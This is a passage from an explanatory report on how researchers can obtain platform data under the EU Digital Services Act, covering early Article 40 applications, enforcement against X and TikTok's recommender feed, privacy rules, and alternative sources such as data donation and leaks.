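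A platform can also go to court. According to a note by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq, a platform that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, within tight time limits. Nobody had tested this when the firm wrote, because Ireland had not yet issued a reasoned request.

Some of the rules favour researchers. Commercial considerations don't automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify tighter conditions. The platform can't forbid standard analytical software unless the reasoned request forbids it. The regulation also allows for researchers combining the platform's data with data from other sources, as a study of grievance must.

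When the regulator issues a reasoned request, it publishes a summary of the research topic and the data. Participants who read this summary would learn that the study was about extremism and might change what they watch. The team could reduce the problem by requesting records from before the summary appeared.

### What happened to the first applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to know how paid political content had spread on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't reliably provide, and for non-public data, including posts that users had reported, data on how videos were shared outside TikTok, and the company's internal moderation guidelines.

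The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026. Goanta and Iamnitchi report in *If at first you don't succeed* that it failed on five of seven points. They had not said enough about their independence, security measures, choice of data and periods, or plans for publishing results without exposing personal data. Although they worked full time at universities, they had also failed to prove that they qualified as researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only advice to the Irish one.

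They accept much of the blame and conclude that an application is a legal procedure, not a grant proposal. They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Relying on this help favours large, wealthy universities. Weller said that each platform requires a separate application, so a team studying several platforms needs a great deal of it.

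The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported 49 applications by 19 May. Most concerned social media, with a focus on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. The next day, Commission official Victor Alamercery said that no researcher had yet obtained access but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Four months later, Weller still had no approvals to report.

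So far, the refusals and delays applicants have faced have come from regulators, not platforms. A platform can't seek changes to a request until a regulator sends it, so it is still unknown how much data TikTok or Meta will hand over when they receive one.

Researchers and platforms may well disagree about what data must be shared. Weller called the platforms' data catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the Act nor the delegated regulation formally defines "data", and argues that platforms exploit this by offering predefined, anonymous totals. Like the totals in transparency reports, these would be nearly useless for testing the claim.

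### Enforcement over public data

The Commission has acted against platforms over paragraph 12, the public-data route. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. About €40 million of that was for obstructing researchers, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. X had interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, reviewed applications inadequately, set quotas too low and prohibited researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping (copying pages automatically). The Commission drew on exchanges and interviews with more than 20 researchers and experts.

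The finding on scraping also matters for audits, because researchers who run test accounts usually break a platform's terms of use, so the platform can threaten them with legal action even if their results are accurate. A right to scrape public posts helps them a little, but a personalised feed is not obviously public data, and the decision on X doesn't settle whether researchers may collect one.

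Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that in October 2025 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok over its handling of public data. The Commission made the same accusation against Meta at the time, over Facebook and Instagram. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case and lets the company respond before any ruling. The Commission has also accepted binding promises on data access from AliExpress, a shopping site.

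### Privacy and security

Platforms have argued that their data are highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell data. The platforms are being inconsistent, but sharing the records is still risky. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's personality quiz. A log of every extremist video that Tom watched could get him fired, even if he agreed with none of them.

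EU law gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs. Impressions and viewing histories can reveal both, even without a survey. Anyone who handles such data needs one legal ground for using personal data at all and a second for using the sensitive kind. The delegated regulation points to these grounds:

| | Ground for personal data | Ground for sensitive data |
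|---|---|---|
| The platform, when it shares the data | Legal obligation | Substantial public interest |
| The researchers, when they analyse them | A task in the public interest, or legitimate interests | Substantial public interest, or scientific research |

A platform can't refuse a valid request merely because the records reveal people's politics. The Act obliges it to share them, and the regulation states that this obligation meets the legal requirement for sensitive data. The researchers must justify their own use of the records in the application and show that they have assessed the risks to the people concerned.

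The German team would need more than its participants' consent. The 2,000 participants can agree to share their own records, but those records may include comments from people who never heard of the study. The team doesn't need other users' names or comments to know which videos Tom saw, so it could ask TikTok to leave them out.

The security argument is strongest for records of how moderation works, because extremists could use them to avoid demotion. This risk justifies controlling access rather than refusing it. When a platform raises such a risk, the regulator must consider how far its access conditions would reduce the danger. For example, researchers can work inside a secure system, where they compare aggrieved users' exposure with that of other users and take away only the totals.

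### What regulators can see

The European Commission can demand documents and data without waiting for an application. It can also interview people, inspect a company's premises and require it to explain its algorithms. In February 2026 it accused TikTok of addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* lists the evidence, which included risk assessments, internal data and documents, TikTok's answers to several requests for information, and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction.

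Internal documents can contain information that impression data can't, such as whether engineers tested a safer ranking and why managers rejected it. Investigators can also use them to find out which experiments exist. A vetted researcher can request the results of an A/B test, but has to know or guess that the platform ran it.

Regulators need to establish whether a company assessed a risk properly and took reasonable measures against it. They can find a company in breach without measuring how much its recommender changed anyone's exposure to extremist content. Most of their evidence stays confidential. The accused company can read the investigation file, but outside researchers can't, so they can't repeat the analysis.

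### The Commission's case on TikTok's "rabbit hole effect"

On 6 November 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of breaching the Act through its For You feed. European officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about topics such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Bot Mutiny, which quotes the press release at length, gives the example of weight-loss videos. If someone repeatedly watches or likes them, the system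 counts this as interest and recommends more.

The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok didn't adequately assess how its algorithm may lead users into rabbit holes, and that it failed to take proportionate, reasonable and effective measures against them. TikTok already tries to vary what people see, but the Commission says this doesn't sufficiently reduce repetition. It also says that tapping "not interested" may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they ask for. Officials told reporters that refreshing the feed helped only briefly.

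The investigators obtained internal documents and data. With advice from specialists in mental health and system design, they also studied roughly 20,000 videos. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those tagged "what I eat in a day". One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The officials kept their specific methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them.

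The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

TikTok rejects the case, saying that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate and distort our platform's architecture and our commitment to user safety", as AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports. It also said that it has a strong record of protecting its users and gives them direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission is separately investigating rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram.

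If the Commission is right, users' behaviour changes what TikTok recommends, which is half of the feedback loop. The point about viewing time is especially relevant to Tom, who might keep receiving hostile videos because he can't stop watching them, even though he has asked not to see them.

The Commission's published findings concern mental health and body image, not extremist content, which TikTok may well treat differently. In the audit by Pecher and colleagues, political videos kept their place in the feed while videos about vaccination almost vanished. The people the Commission worries about also aren't necessarily aggrieved. And the Commission hasn't published the figures needed to test the claim, such as how many similar videos users saw on the For You feed and how many they would have seen on another feed.

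### Risk reports and audits

Every large platform must publish an annual assessment of the risks it creates, and an outside auditor must check its compliance. TikTok's 2025 report shows how little these documents can reveal. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the report handles "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for repeated videos on one theme. TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repetition may harm their well-being even if each video follows the rules.

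TikTok then groups this risk with others, such as excessive use and social comparison, and rates them as a single category. It rates the severity "Medium-High", the probability "Likely", and the risk left after its safeguards "Medium". Isola found little information on how often TikTok recommends similar videos after a first viewing, or on whether they become more extreme. TikTok supports the "Medium" rating partly with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules. But its main safeguard against repetition applies to videos that it allows, so readers can't tell from the number of removals whether that safeguard works.

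The 2026 Digital Services Act risk reports are now appearing, and child safety is their main subject. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, also find much more about generative AI than in the previous year. They stress that the reports don't establish whether platforms are keeping users safe. Auditors can be critical, and one rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, but compliance ratings don't measure what people saw.

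The reports are still useful for planning, because a platform's data catalogue should include data on the risks that the platform has identified. If TikTok rates the risk of repeated content, researchers can ask for the data behind the rating.

### Cooperation, donation, leaks and lawsuits

Researchers can also look elsewhere, though each source leaves out something that a full test needs.

| Source | What it can provide | What is usually missing |
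|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with a platform | Potentially every record, and randomly assigned feeds | Independence from the company |
| Data donation | A person's own viewing, likes and follows, sometimes over years | Candidate sets, propensities and the content of deleted posts |
| Browser panels | What a website showed each participant, and what they clicked | Phone apps |
| Risk reports and audits | The company's account of its risks and safeguards | Records of individual users |
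| Leaks | Internal studies, including unpublished experiments | Raw data and full methods |
| Court disclosure | Internal documents, sworn testimony and perhaps the claimant's own records | Comparable users, and often permission to publish |

Of these, only cooperation with the company could allow the full trial, including changes to how the recommender learns. But the company can end the cooperation at any time, and it can change the ranking during a study, as happened during the Meta election studies.

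Data donation needs no permission from the platform. EU law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which they can pass on to researchers. TikTok's file includes a history of the videos a person has watched, with times. This comes close to a record of exposure, because videos in the feed start automatically. The file also includes viewing on phones, which browser panels don't cover. But it doesn't record why TikTok chose each video, and links to deleted videos no longer work.

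Many people won't go to the trouble of requesting and sharing a file. If 5% of users are aggrieved and a fifth of those agree to donate their files, researchers would have to survey 25,000 people to obtain the records of 250 aggrieved users, which would still be affordable.

Leaks have supplied some of the best-known evidence, including Facebook's 64% figure. A more recent leak could be more valuable. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of a control group, about 10% of the platform's users, from whom TikTok had withheld design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a member of the group, had been seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. US senators demanded answers from TikTok in August 2026.

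If TikTok chose the control group at random, it has already run a large experiment on repeated content. If 5% of users are aggrieved, even one million users would include about 50,000 aggrieved ones, several times the number a trial would need to detect a modest rise in heavy consumption. Researchers would still need a measure of grievance from before the experiment, and the published account doesn't establish whether the harmful subjects included extremism. But with a leak like this, researchers know what to request. A vetted researcher could ask for the EU results of that experiment by name, and TikTok would find it hard to reply that the data don't exist.

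In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Courts often keep these documents confidential, and a settlement may end the case before anyone presents them in public. Lawsuits about extremism may end before discovery. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that platforms had helped the group, in part by recommending its content. The Supreme Court ruled against them based on their complaint alone, so they never obtained the platforms' records.

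Documents from lawsuits and leaks have the same bias. Whistleblowers and lawyers suing a company choose documents that support their case, and the company's defence team chooses ones that support the company. An internal memo about an alarming experiment may be accurate, but researchers need to see the other experiments too.

### The UK and the US

Britain has no working equivalent of Article 40. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023, but academics can't. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to give researchers information about online safety, but until they do, the Act gives researchers no right to any records. In the meantime, British academics can apply under the EU's rules, though only to study risks in the EU. That would do little to address the lack of evidence on extremism in the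 UK, which the Home Affairs Committee complained about.

American researchers depend mainly on platforms' cooperation, donated data, browser panels and documents from court cases. Senators have repeatedly proposed a Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would make platforms share data with approved researchers, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. Some states, including California, give residents a right to copies of their own data, which researchers can ask them to donate. Nearly all the surveys, browsing records and feed experiments described earlier come from the US, but only the EU grants a general legal right to non-public records. The first team to gain access under Article 40 may therefore have to measure grievance again, among Europeans, before it can use the records.
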